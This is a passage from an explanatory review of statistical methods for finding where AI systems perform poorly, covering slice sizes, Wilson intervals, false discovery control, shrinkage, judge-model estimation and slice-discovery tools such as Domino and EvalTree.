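| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
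| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The reversal is often stronger in smaller subsets. On 30,000 of the X-rays, 42% of the set, the correlation was −0.99. These results are compatible with the no-reversal proof because the models that are better overall make up the loss on the remaining X-rays. If a model is one point worse on 77% of the X-rays, it has to be more than 3.3 points better on the other 23% to be better overall.

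The optimiser itself might create the reversal. Models differ in many ways, so there will always be some images that weaker models happen to get right and stronger ones get wrong, and a search can collect them. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to tune the method and the last 20% to measure the correlations in the table. In a stricter test on X-rays, they used different families of network design for selection and measurement. The correlation changed in strength, but the conclusion held.

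For comparison, a random subset of the same size, 30,000 X-rays, gave a correlation of 0.85, and the 30,000 that models most often misclassified gave 0.26, so the method wasn't just collecting hard cases. The share of X-rays showing no abnormality was 39% in the selected subset and 38% in the whole set, so the method wasn't collecting one kind of answer either. Independently selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict.

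These checks make it unlikely that the reversal is purely an artefact for the X-rays and the online comments. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and for hospital 5, where a few unusual models may be responsible for the reversal. Models that link images with text, and that hadn't been trained on the original data for this task, showed no reversal on any of the five image collections tested, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that both sets of images may have been equally new to those models, or equally familiar.

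A more important limit for finding a competence boundary is that the researchers held out models but not images, so they didn't test whether someone could recognise a new image as belonging to the problem subset. The recorded attributes give only a faint clue. A label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining of the lung applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all of them, too small a difference to sort patients by. AI-generated descriptions, such as "motion blur" for the wildlife photographs, were inconsistent. A hospital can conclude that the model that performs best elsewhere may not be the best for many of its patients, but it can't tell which patients those are.

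Press coverage made the result sound stronger. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets that meet the −0.3 threshold. At that level, models that do better on average tend to do worse on the subset, but there are many exceptions, so the best model on average need not be the worst there.

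### When a gap is not a defect

A gap between two slices of one system's record needs similar care to interpret. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across groups, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict.

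For example, suppose a system predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, as accurately as their records allow. It is right 95% of the time for clear-cut patients and 60% for borderline ones. Its accuracy will be 88% at a clinic where 80% of patients are clear-cut, and 67% at one where only 20% are. If the second clinic requires 80% accuracy, its patients are still outside the system's competence boundary, but no other system using the same records would do better.

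Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to find out what explains a gap between a system's performance on a group and on the whole population. An analyst weights cases from the whole population so that their mix matches the group's on some chosen property, then compares the system's performance on the weighted population with its performance on the group. If the two agree, the difference in mix explains the gap. In the example, weighting all patients to match the second clinic's mix of clear-cut and borderline cases would give 67%, the same as the system's result at that clinic.

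The right property to match on depends on how the groups differ. If the same patient details lead to the same outcomes in both groups, the analyst should match on those details. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, matching on the true diagnosis works, as long as the system doesn't use group membership. If the same details mean different things in different groups, neither kind of matching works. Matching on the system's own risk score can then explain the gap, but only if the system predicts as well as possible for each group. Using the system's output is acceptable here because the comparison is between groups of patients, not systems.

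A gap that disappears after weighting may still reflect a poor system. Suppose one branch office sends mostly typed invoices and another mostly handwritten ones. Matching on handwriting would completely explain the gap between the offices, even though the system reads handwriting badly and a better one might not. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighting can't separate errors no system could avoid from errors due to poor training. Weighting also can't correct a log whose cases were selected in some unknown way.

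Their tests on US census data show how the method can separate two gaps that look alike. They trained models to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 and whether someone had public health insurance, and compared results by race and ethnicity. Differences in the recorded details explained much of the gap for income but generally not for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, so at least part of the original model's shortfall was avoidable.

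## How many cases does a slice need?

An analyst needs to know whether chance could have produced a gap between two slices before asking what explains it. Chance matters most in small slices, and dividing a log finely enough to find a weakness produces many of them. Few evaluators check for chance, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

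### The uncertainty of one slice

Suppose an AI system got 14 of the 20 cases in a slice right. Its success rate was 70%, but a user wants to know the rate it would reach on many more cases of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that true rate. If analysts calculated such an interval for each of many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of cases. For 14 correct out of 20, it runs from 49.9% to 90.1%. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, so it can be very inaccurate for small samples. If the system gets all 20 cases right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, even though 20 correct cases don't prove that the system never fails.

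Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow. Two methods worked well at every size: a simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, which is

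(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14 of 20, z²/n is 0.192, so the centre is (0.7 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.668. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.0105 + 0.0024)/1.192 = 0.187. The interval therefore runs from 48.1% to 85.5%. For 20 of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%.

If a use requires 90% accuracy, the Wilson interval puts this slice outside the competence boundary, whereas the textbook interval is inconclusive. If the use requires 80%, 20 cases are too few to tell whether the slice meets that requirement.

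Sources disagree on the minimum number of cases. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for success rates on fewer than 100 cases, but Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports nothing for fewer than 15 cases. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three attempts. The interval may well be valid for so few attempts, but it is too wide to be much use. Three successes in three attempts give a range of 44% to 100%.

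A slice with no failures allows a simpler calculation. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Twenty cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 15%, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above 1%. If one case fails, it takes about 475. Good systems will often fall short of this standard, since one that fails on 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

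All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If 20 invoices come from four suppliers, and the system can't read one supplier's handwriting, five failures have a single cause. The slice is closer to four pieces of evidence than to 20. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models on games, with many trials sharing the same prompt and history. Intervals that allowed for the shared material were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, those trials gave about as much information as a seventeenth as many independent ones. A log should therefore record which supplier, customer or document each case came from, so that analysts can count sources as well as cases.

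### Telling 90% from 80%, and from 88%

The table shows how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a weak slice, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The middle column compares the slice with a fixed standard of 90%. The last column compares it with another slice whose true rate is 90%, and gives the number of cases needed in each slice.

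| True success rate of the weak slice | Cases, against a fixed 90% | Cases in each slice, against a slice at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 62 |
| 80% | 86 | 199 |
| 85% | 316 | 686 |
| 88% | 1,856 | 3,841 |

Comparing two slices takes more cases because both rates are uncertain. The number also grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a two-point gap takes about 20 times as many cases as detecting a ten-point gap. Few slices of a real log will have 1,856 graded cases, so in practice a sliced track record can locate a competence boundary where performance drops steeply, but not where it declines by a point or two from one kind of task to the next.

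Small slices can reveal severe failures. Suppose an analyst treats 15 or fewer successes out of 20 as a warning. A slice with a true success rate of 90% triggers the warning 4% of the time, and a slice at 80% triggers it only 37% of the time. But a slice at 56%, like the handwritten invoices, triggers it 98% of the time.

### How crossing properties thins out the slices

Subject, task type and difficulty may all affect performance, so it's natural to combine them. Suppose a law firm's assistant has a log of 10,000 graded tasks in 20 subjects, five task types and five levels of difficulty, spread as evenly as possible. The last column of the table shows the Wilson interval for a slice in which the assistant got 90% right.

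| Slices defined by | Number of slices | Cases in each | Interval around 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 20 | 500 | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| Subject and task type | 100 | 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| Subject, task type and difficulty | 500 | 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% |

Real logs are much less even. If 2% of the tasks concern maritime law, 10% involve drafting and 10% are in the hardest group, and these properties are unrelated, the log will have about two very hard maritime drafting tasks.

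Benchmarks have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which then had around 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which contained fewer than three problems. Adding cases can be expensive. The same paper cites CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and lawyers labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million.

### The worst of a hundred slices

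Thin slices are a bigger problem when there are many of them. Suppose a system's true success rate is 90% in each of 100 slices, and each slice has 20 cases. Each slice has a 4.3% chance of scoring 75% or less, so about four slices will do so by luck. In two thirds of such logs, the worst slice will score 70% or less. The Wilson interval for 14 of 20 excludes 90%, which is informative if only that slice was examined, but the same result is unremarkable for the worst of 100 slices.

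The risk of at least one false alarm grows quickly with the number of tests. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the risk exceeds 64% for 20 independent tests and 99% for 100 (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025).

One remedy is to limit the chance of even one false alarm. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 100 slices has to pass a test at 0.05%. This is so strict that it will miss many real weaknesses. An analyst who can tolerate a few false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to flagging groups that a system serves badly.

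1. For each slice, calculate a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if the slice met the standard.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with α/m, the second with 2α/m, the third with 3α/m and so on, where m is the number of slices and α is the tolerated false discovery rate.
4. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flag that slice and every slice before it in the list.

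With a standard of 90% and 20 cases, the p-value is 0.011 for 14 right answers, 0.0024 for 13 and 0.0004 for 12. If α is 10% and there are 100 slices, the first threshold is 0.001, so a lone weak slice is flagged only if it has 12 or fewer right answers. But if twelve slices each had 14 right answers, the procedure would flag all of them, because the twelfth threshold is 0.012. Flagging them is reasonable because luck alone would produce about one such slice in 100, so most of the twelve probably fall below the standard.

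Without such control, false discoveries can outnumber true ones. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write long summaries. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns these methods reported were false. The researchers then had each method use half its queries to find patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs, with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when patterns overlap. The false discovery rate fell to about the 10% target, but true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by adjusting to the number of patterns it has tested, so the number doesn't have to be guessed in advance.

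### Looking at a log while it grows

A log gains cases every week, so an analyst can keep testing a suspicious slice until the p-value drops below 0.05. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks continuously is certain to get such a p-value eventually, even if nothing is wrong. Practitioners often do something similar with 10 to 50 cases, using the results so far to decide what to grade next and when to stop.

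Zhou and colleagues replace the p-value with a bet. To test whether a slice meets a 90% standard, with 80% as the alternative, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. If the true success rate is 90%, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks.

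After 14 successes and 6 failures, the auditor has $12.30, which isn't enough. With 13 successes and 7 failures, the auditor would have had $27.70. But the auditor can grade more cases and continue the bet, whereas adding cases this way would invalidate an ordinary p-value. In the study's experiments, tests of this kind sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

Madras and colleagues use similar bets in their many-pattern tests, and the required winnings grow with the number of patterns. With 100 slices and a 10% false discovery rate, the bets on a lone weak slice would have to turn $1 into $1,000.

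### Testing the worst slices again

Another safeguard against the worst-slice illusion is to collect new cases from the slices that looked worst. If the system got 14 of 20 cases right in a slice where its true rate is 90%, it should get around 90% of the new cases right. The analyst has to judge the slice on the new cases alone, because the first 20 were the reason for choosing it.

This also takes much less grading than enlarging every slice. Giving each of the five worst slices 86 new cases takes 430 grades, compared with 8,600 for all 100 slices. Five tests still have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm, but correcting for five tests reduces sensitivity far less than correcting for 100.

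Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much an apparent pattern can shrink when it is checked on other data. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, and checked 34 properties of the questions in one half of the data. Only a high density of entity phrases passed their first screen. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower in that half, but only 5 points lower in the other half. The original p-value was 0.008, but a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for the 34 properties raised it to 0.28, so the correction would also have screened out this property.

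The decoy screen compares each property with decoys, which are randomly shuffled copies of the properties. In simulations of the main LongBench audit with no real patterns, the decoy screen followed by a check on held-out data still reported at least one pattern 8.5% of the time. Benjamini–Hochberg, the standard method, did so 1.4% of the time with the same check, so it seems the better choice.

But splitting a small log in two makes real gaps harder to confirm. With 160 cases in total, the decoy procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points in only 9% of simulations. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the gap was about 36 points. An audit of this size that confirms no weak slices is therefore poor evidence that the system performs evenly.

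With more data, patterns can hold up well. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, used data on 30,510 patients from a heart attack trial to find groups for which six models misjudged the risk of death. The estimates from the patients used to find the groups correlated strongly with estimates from patients set aside to check them. They considered a minimum of 50 patients per group a practical balance between stable results and keeping enough groups, though the right minimum will depend on the data.

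### What the meval toolbox adds

Sutariya and Petersen (2025) put several of these safeguards into *meval*, free software for medical imaging. It takes a table of predictions, correct answers and patient details, and compares performance across groups and combinations of groups, using Wilson intervals for success rates. Users set a minimum group size and the maximum number of properties to combine, which limits the number of thin slices.

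More unusually, meval compares each group with patients who differ on every property that defines it, so it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This takes one test per group, whereas testing every pair among 100 groups would take 4,950, and the analyst doesn't choose which groups to test after seeing the results. For each test, the software repeatedly shuffles patients between the two groups to see how large a difference chance can produce. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni that also limits the chance of any false alarm.

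This comparison leaves out young men and older women, and it will show no difference if a system fails equally often on young women and older men. To locate a competence boundary, it would often be more useful to compare each group's success rate with the rate that the use requires.

Sutariya and Petersen's two case studies also show that a real gap can have different causes. A skin lesion classifier differed significantly between groups in accuracy but not in AUC, and they attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in how common malignant lesions were. On 1,757 chest X-rays, another system wrongly cleared patients with disease at significantly different rates by race, again with no significant difference in AUC. Using the same score threshold for every group had produced different balances between missed disease and false alarms, so a hospital might check the threshold before replacing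 the system.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

Corrections for multiple tests help an analyst decide which slices to flag, but they don't give a better estimate of any slice's success rate. Shrinkage can do that by using information from the other slices. The standard version is the Fay–Herriot model, which two statisticians developed in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places where surveys had reached few people. Kawano and colleagues apply it to AI evaluation. The estimate for a slice is

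γz + (1 − γ)m, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here z is the slice's own success rate and m is the rate estimated for it from the other slices. The sampling variance d measures how much z would vary from sample to sample, and σ² is the variance of the slices' true rates around m. A slice with few cases has a large d, so γ is small and the estimate stays close to m.

If the average over all slices is 90% and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, then for the slice with 14 of 20 right, d = 0.7 × 0.3/20 = 0.0105, σ² = 0.05² = 0.0025 and γ = 0.0025/0.013 = 0.19. The estimate is 0.19 × 70% + 0.81 × 90%, or about 86%. If the true rates are spread like this, 86% is a much better guess than 70%, because a slice with 14 of 20 right probably scored below its true rate. With 140 of 200 right, the estimate would be 76%, because the slice's own record would get 70% of the weight.

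The calculation is less exact than it looks, because d also comes from the same 20 cases. If the analyst calculated d from the overall rate of 90% instead, the estimate would be 83%. The problem is worse for a slice with 20 of 20 right, because its estimated d is zero and the formula doesn't shrink its estimate from 100%. Kawano and colleagues left such slices out of the comparison in their benchmark study.

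The main danger of shrinkage is that it can conceal a real weakness. Suppose a slice's true rate is 55% and the system gets 11 of 20 cases right. With the same mean and standard deviation, the shrunken estimate is 84%, so a manager who requires 80% would approve the slice. The formula treats a true rate of 55% as nearly impossible because it is seven standard deviations below the mean. But AI systems can fail badly on one kind of task and do well on everything else, as the chest drain case showed. Shrinkage reduces the average error over all slices, but it may increase the error on the few slices that matter most for finding the boundary.

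A report should therefore give the raw rate and its interval beside the shrunken estimate. Choosing m more carefully also helps. The full model predicts m from known properties of each slice, so the estimate for a slice of handwritten invoices can move toward the rate for other handwriting instead of the rate for all invoices.

### Adding cheap predictions

Human grading is expensive, but there is often other information about the many ungraded cases in a log. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another system's answers, can assess all of them cheaply. For benchmark questions, earlier models' results are often available. Prediction-powered estimation combines predictions from these sources with a smaller number of reliable grades.

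Suppose a slice has 500 conversations and the judge passes 88% of them. People grade a random 20 and pass 14, or 70%, while the judge passes 17 of the same 20, or 85%. The judge's pass rate was 15 points too high on those 20, so the estimate for the slice is 88 − 15 = 73%. Equivalently, the 20 conversations seem slightly harder than the rest, since the judge passed 85% of them and 88% overall, so we add 3 points to the human pass rate of 70%.

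If the judge and the people disagreed on only three conversations, the standard error falls from 10.2 points to 8.0. But if the judge predicts human grades poorly, the correction adds more noise than it removes. A tuned version therefore multiplies the 3-point adjustment by a factor λ, estimated from the data. λ is near 1 for a good predictor and near 0 for a useless one.

Arawjo's simulations show that skipping the human grades is unsafe even if the judge usually agrees with people. Ordinary statistical tests on raw judge grades produced too many false positives. For most measures of agreement on five-point ratings, the problem was worst when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often describe as "almost perfect". A judge's consistent bias doesn't average out as the number of cases grows, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

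Even a decent judge adds only a modest amount of information. Arawjo estimates that when the squared correlation between judge and human grades is 0.4, adding the judge makes a set of human grades about as informative as a set 1.5 times its size. Twenty human grades would then be equivalent to about 30, still far short of the 86 needed to tell 80% from 90%. Arawjo advises against using a judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2. The method can also do worse than human grades alone when there are very few human grades, so evalstats requires at least 15.

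### A test on 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues combined prediction-powered estimation with shrinkage and tested the combined method on data with known answers. They used 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of language models, divided into 34 task types from five benchmarks. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on each task type from a random 10% of its results, about 27 per task type, and repeated the sampling 100 times.

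The experiment compared three kinds of prediction that take little compute: the answers of a small model specialised in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and each question's historical difficulty (the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly). The small models' answers had correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 with phi-4's results, and historical difficulty had a correlation of 0.61. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error over the 34 task types, where 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points.

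| Method | Maths specialist | Small general model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task type's own sample | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Plain prediction-powered estimate | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Tuned, then shrunk toward a prediction | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| The same, with the five benchmarks as groups | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

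Using historical difficulty, the best method cut the error from 0.082 to 0.059. This was almost as large a reduction as doubling the sample with another 932 results and using no predictions, which would have cut the error to 0.056. The weak predictors made the plain method worse than using no predictions, but tuning prevented this.

Shrinking every task type's estimate toward one overall average, without any predictions, reduced the error only from 0.0819 to 0.0804. The formula may explain this small reduction: if true accuracy varies across task types by much more than the sampling error, γ is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. Most of the gain came from shrinking each estimate toward a good prediction for that task type.

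A predictor's accuracy on single questions was a poor guide to its accuracy on task types. The two small models were almost equally good at predicting phi-4's individual results, but the general model was much better at predicting which task types phi-4 would do badly on. The specialist model was good at mathematics and bad at following instructions, so its averages were misleading. Grouping the task types by benchmark corrected some of this error.

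The best method's intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time, close to the intended 95%. That figure is an average over task types, so the intervals for an unusual task type could have been less reliable. An error of 5.9 points is also large for drawing a boundary. Estimates with that error can separate a task type at 60% from one at 90%, but not one at 88% from one at 90%.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

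A company that has graded 10% of its log can't check which method is most accurate. Kawano and colleagues developed a way to choose a method and tried it on PRISM, a set of conversations in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. They treated each pairing of a model with one of three conversation types as a slice, which gave 63 slices. The sample had 6,837 ratings, about 108 per slice. A small language model, gpt-5-nano, predicted the ratings for all 68,371 responses for about six dollars in total.

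The method is a form of cross-validation, which tests an estimate on data that played no part in producing it.

1. Divide the graded cases in each slice at random into five parts.
2. Apply each candidate method to four parts, and compare its estimate for every slice with the plain average of the fifth.
3. Repeat this for each part and average the squared differences.
4. Subtract the error that comes from the fifth part being a small, noisy sample.
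5. Correct for sampling error that all five parts share.

The last step is needed because a sample may happen to contain too many satisfied users. All five parts will then tend to be too favourable, and a method that follows the sample closely will look better than it is. The correction subtracts d, the sampling variance of the plain average, from the candidate's error score and adds twice the covariance between the plain average and the candidate's estimate. This raises the plain average's score by d, because its covariance with itself is d, and lowers the score of a method that uses no grades by d, because the covariance is then zero.

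The table shows the scores from one sample, converted to rating points, and the true errors over 100 samples. "Details" means the length of the response, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user chose it over the alternatives.

| Candidate | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| Tuned prediction, judge only | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| Tuned prediction, judge and details | 2.39 | 2.15 |
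| With shrinkage, judge only | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| With shrinkage, judge and details | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| With shrinkage and grouping, judge only | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| With shrinkage and grouping, judge and details | 1.72 | 1.72 |

The method put all seven candidates in the right order. It underestimated the best candidate's error in this sample, but over 100 samples the error it reported for the candidate it chose averaged 1.07 times the true error. Ordinary cross-validation, without the corrections, chose equally good candidates but reported four times the true error. Splitting the grades evenly between fitting and checking overstated the error by a factor of 2.6. The corrections are therefore mainly useful for judging whether the chosen estimates are accurate enough to act on or whether someone needs to grade more cases.

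Grouping the slices by language model helped when the judge was the only predictor but hurt once the details were included. On the leaderboard, it had helped with every predictor. No single method is best for all logs, so it is worth running the comparison each time. All these methods also assume that the graded cases are a random sample of each slice. Cross-validation can't detect a biased choice of cases, because every part has the same bias.

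The winning method narrowed the intervals most in the quarter of slices with the least precise ratings, from an average of 15 points to 7. Those slices also had the lowest satisfaction. Some of this gain may depend on knowing which responses users chose, which was unusually informative because users rated those responses at 82 on average and the others at 54. The method would probably help less with a log that doesn't record such choices.

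## How should the slices be chosen?

The tests in the previous section apply to slices that are already defined. Those slices can come from categories set in advance, from an algorithm that searches for clusters of errors, or from a language model that labels each task with the skills it requires.

### Categories set in advance

Most people slice by whatever is already in the data. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluation results. They found 17 slicing properties, used 282 times in total. Of these uses, 124 relied on existing labels such as subject or language, 109 on simple calculations such as text length, 46 on matching patterns in the text, and only three on machine learning.

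Categories like these are easy to apply, and their meaning stays the same from month to month. The analyst also chooses them before seeing any errors, so there are usually few enough to test properly. But they may not match the inputs on which the system fails. Suppose a developer suspects that a filter for abusive comments wrongly flags harmless remarks about Muslims. Searching the log for "muslim" or "islam" will miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

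Yang and colleagues built a tool called SemSlicer for this situation. The developer types "Muslim", the tool turns the word into a yes-or-no question with a few worked examples, and a language model answers the question for every comment in the log. The developer can therefore slice by almost any property they can describe. They still have to suspect the property first, which is why hidden stratification can go unnoticed even with a careful list of categories.

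### Searching for clusters of errors

An algorithm can look for weak slices that nobody suspected. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a well-known example for images, does this in three steps.

1. Embed. Convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a model trained on images and their captions. Images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Slice. Sort the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction. One group might contain photographs of empty sky in which the system has detected a bird.
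3. Describe. Average the embeddings in a group, subtract the average for the group's most common class, and find the phrase that best matches what is left. The phrases come from a prepared list of thousands.

In the second step, the algorithm scores how well an image fits group j as

P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

where z is the embedding, y the correct label and ŷ the system's prediction. It adjusts the groups until the images as a whole fit them as well as possible. If γ is zero, the groups depend only on what the images look like. A larger γ produces groups that share a type of error, but the images in them may have less in common.

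Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems, each with at least one known weak slice. The slices were weak because they were rare, because many of their labels were wrong, or because the system relied on a misleading correlate. Domino found 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, the first phrase it chose to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

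So Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices, even though every problem contained one. It was also weaker on slices caused by a correlate, such as the chest drains that misled the pneumothorax system. On photographs with this kind of slice, a much simpler method did better by only sorting the images by correct label and prediction, which put false alarms in one group and misses in another. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give people a false sense of security.

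Domino's groups are also hard to use on new work. The algorithm uses the correct label to assign an image to a group, and nobody knows the correct label of a new image. A user therefore has to rely on the embedding alone or on a description of the group, and the description may be wrong.

### A tidy cluster can be misleading

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could work out a system's weaknesses from such groups. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot and, for comparison, four made up of randomly chosen errors.

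The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, with up to 20 photographs from each, and for each one described the kind of photograph on which the network did badly. This gave 180 descriptions, or hypotheses, with three people describing each slice.

The researchers then looked for new photographs that fitted each description. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's detection rate on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs (15 or more) to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) were correct.

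| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors in the share of correct hypotheses was statistically significant. Domino was clearly useful, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong, and a developer who acted on one of those would collect new training data needlessly. The 44 unchecked hypotheses, which described kinds of photograph that were hard to find, could change these shares in either direction.

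Most importantly, Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the number of photographs in a slice that fitted a hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Earlier researchers had often treated coherence, meaning how much the photographs in a slice have in common, as a sign that the algorithm had found a real weakness.

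This is less surprising given how the algorithms choose photographs. Suppose 200 photographs show giraffes behind trees, and the network detects the giraffe in 140 of them, or 70%, the same rate as for giraffes in general. An algorithm that favours errors can fill a slice with 20 of the 60 misses and none of the 140 successes, and anyone who looks at the slice will conclude that the network can't detect giraffes behind trees.

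People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and they gave three different ones for 30%. Specialists who know their own data might do better than students looking at everyday photographs, but nobody tested that here.

Recent methods are designed to get a more reliable explanation from the system itself. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses networks that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts. It identifies which concepts would change the diagnosis most if altered, then groups the errors by the system's predictions for those concepts. It outperformed earlier methods at finding known biases, but it works only on networks built this way. It also groups only the errors, so an analyst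 still has to count the successes that fit the same description to calculate the group's success rate.

### Labelling tasks with the skills they need

Language models can label tasks without knowing which ones the system failed. This avoids the giraffe problem because successes and failures are labeled the same way. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels to arrange a whole benchmark as a tree.

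1. Label. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each question requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. Embed. Another model converts each description into an embedding.
3. Divide. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups with similar descriptions, choosing the number of groups that separates them best. It then splits each group in the same way, until every branch ends in a single question.
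4. Name. Working from the bottom up, a language model summarises the capabilities below each branching point, or node.

The tree is the same for every system tested on the benchmark. To find one system's weaknesses, EvalTree starts at the top and tests whether the system's accuracy at each node is significantly below a level τ that the user chooses. It reports a node as a weakness if accuracy is significantly below τ at the node and at all its sufficiently large children. Otherwise it continues down the tree, stopping when the nodes become too small.

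Suppose τ is 70% and a system gets 120 of 200 algebra questions right. That is significantly below 70%, but the system got 90 of 100 right on basic operations and 30 of 100 on abstract algebra, the two children of the algebra node. EvalTree therefore reports abstract algebra instead of algebra, or something more specific if the system does well on part of abstract algebra too. In a real example, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions right on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

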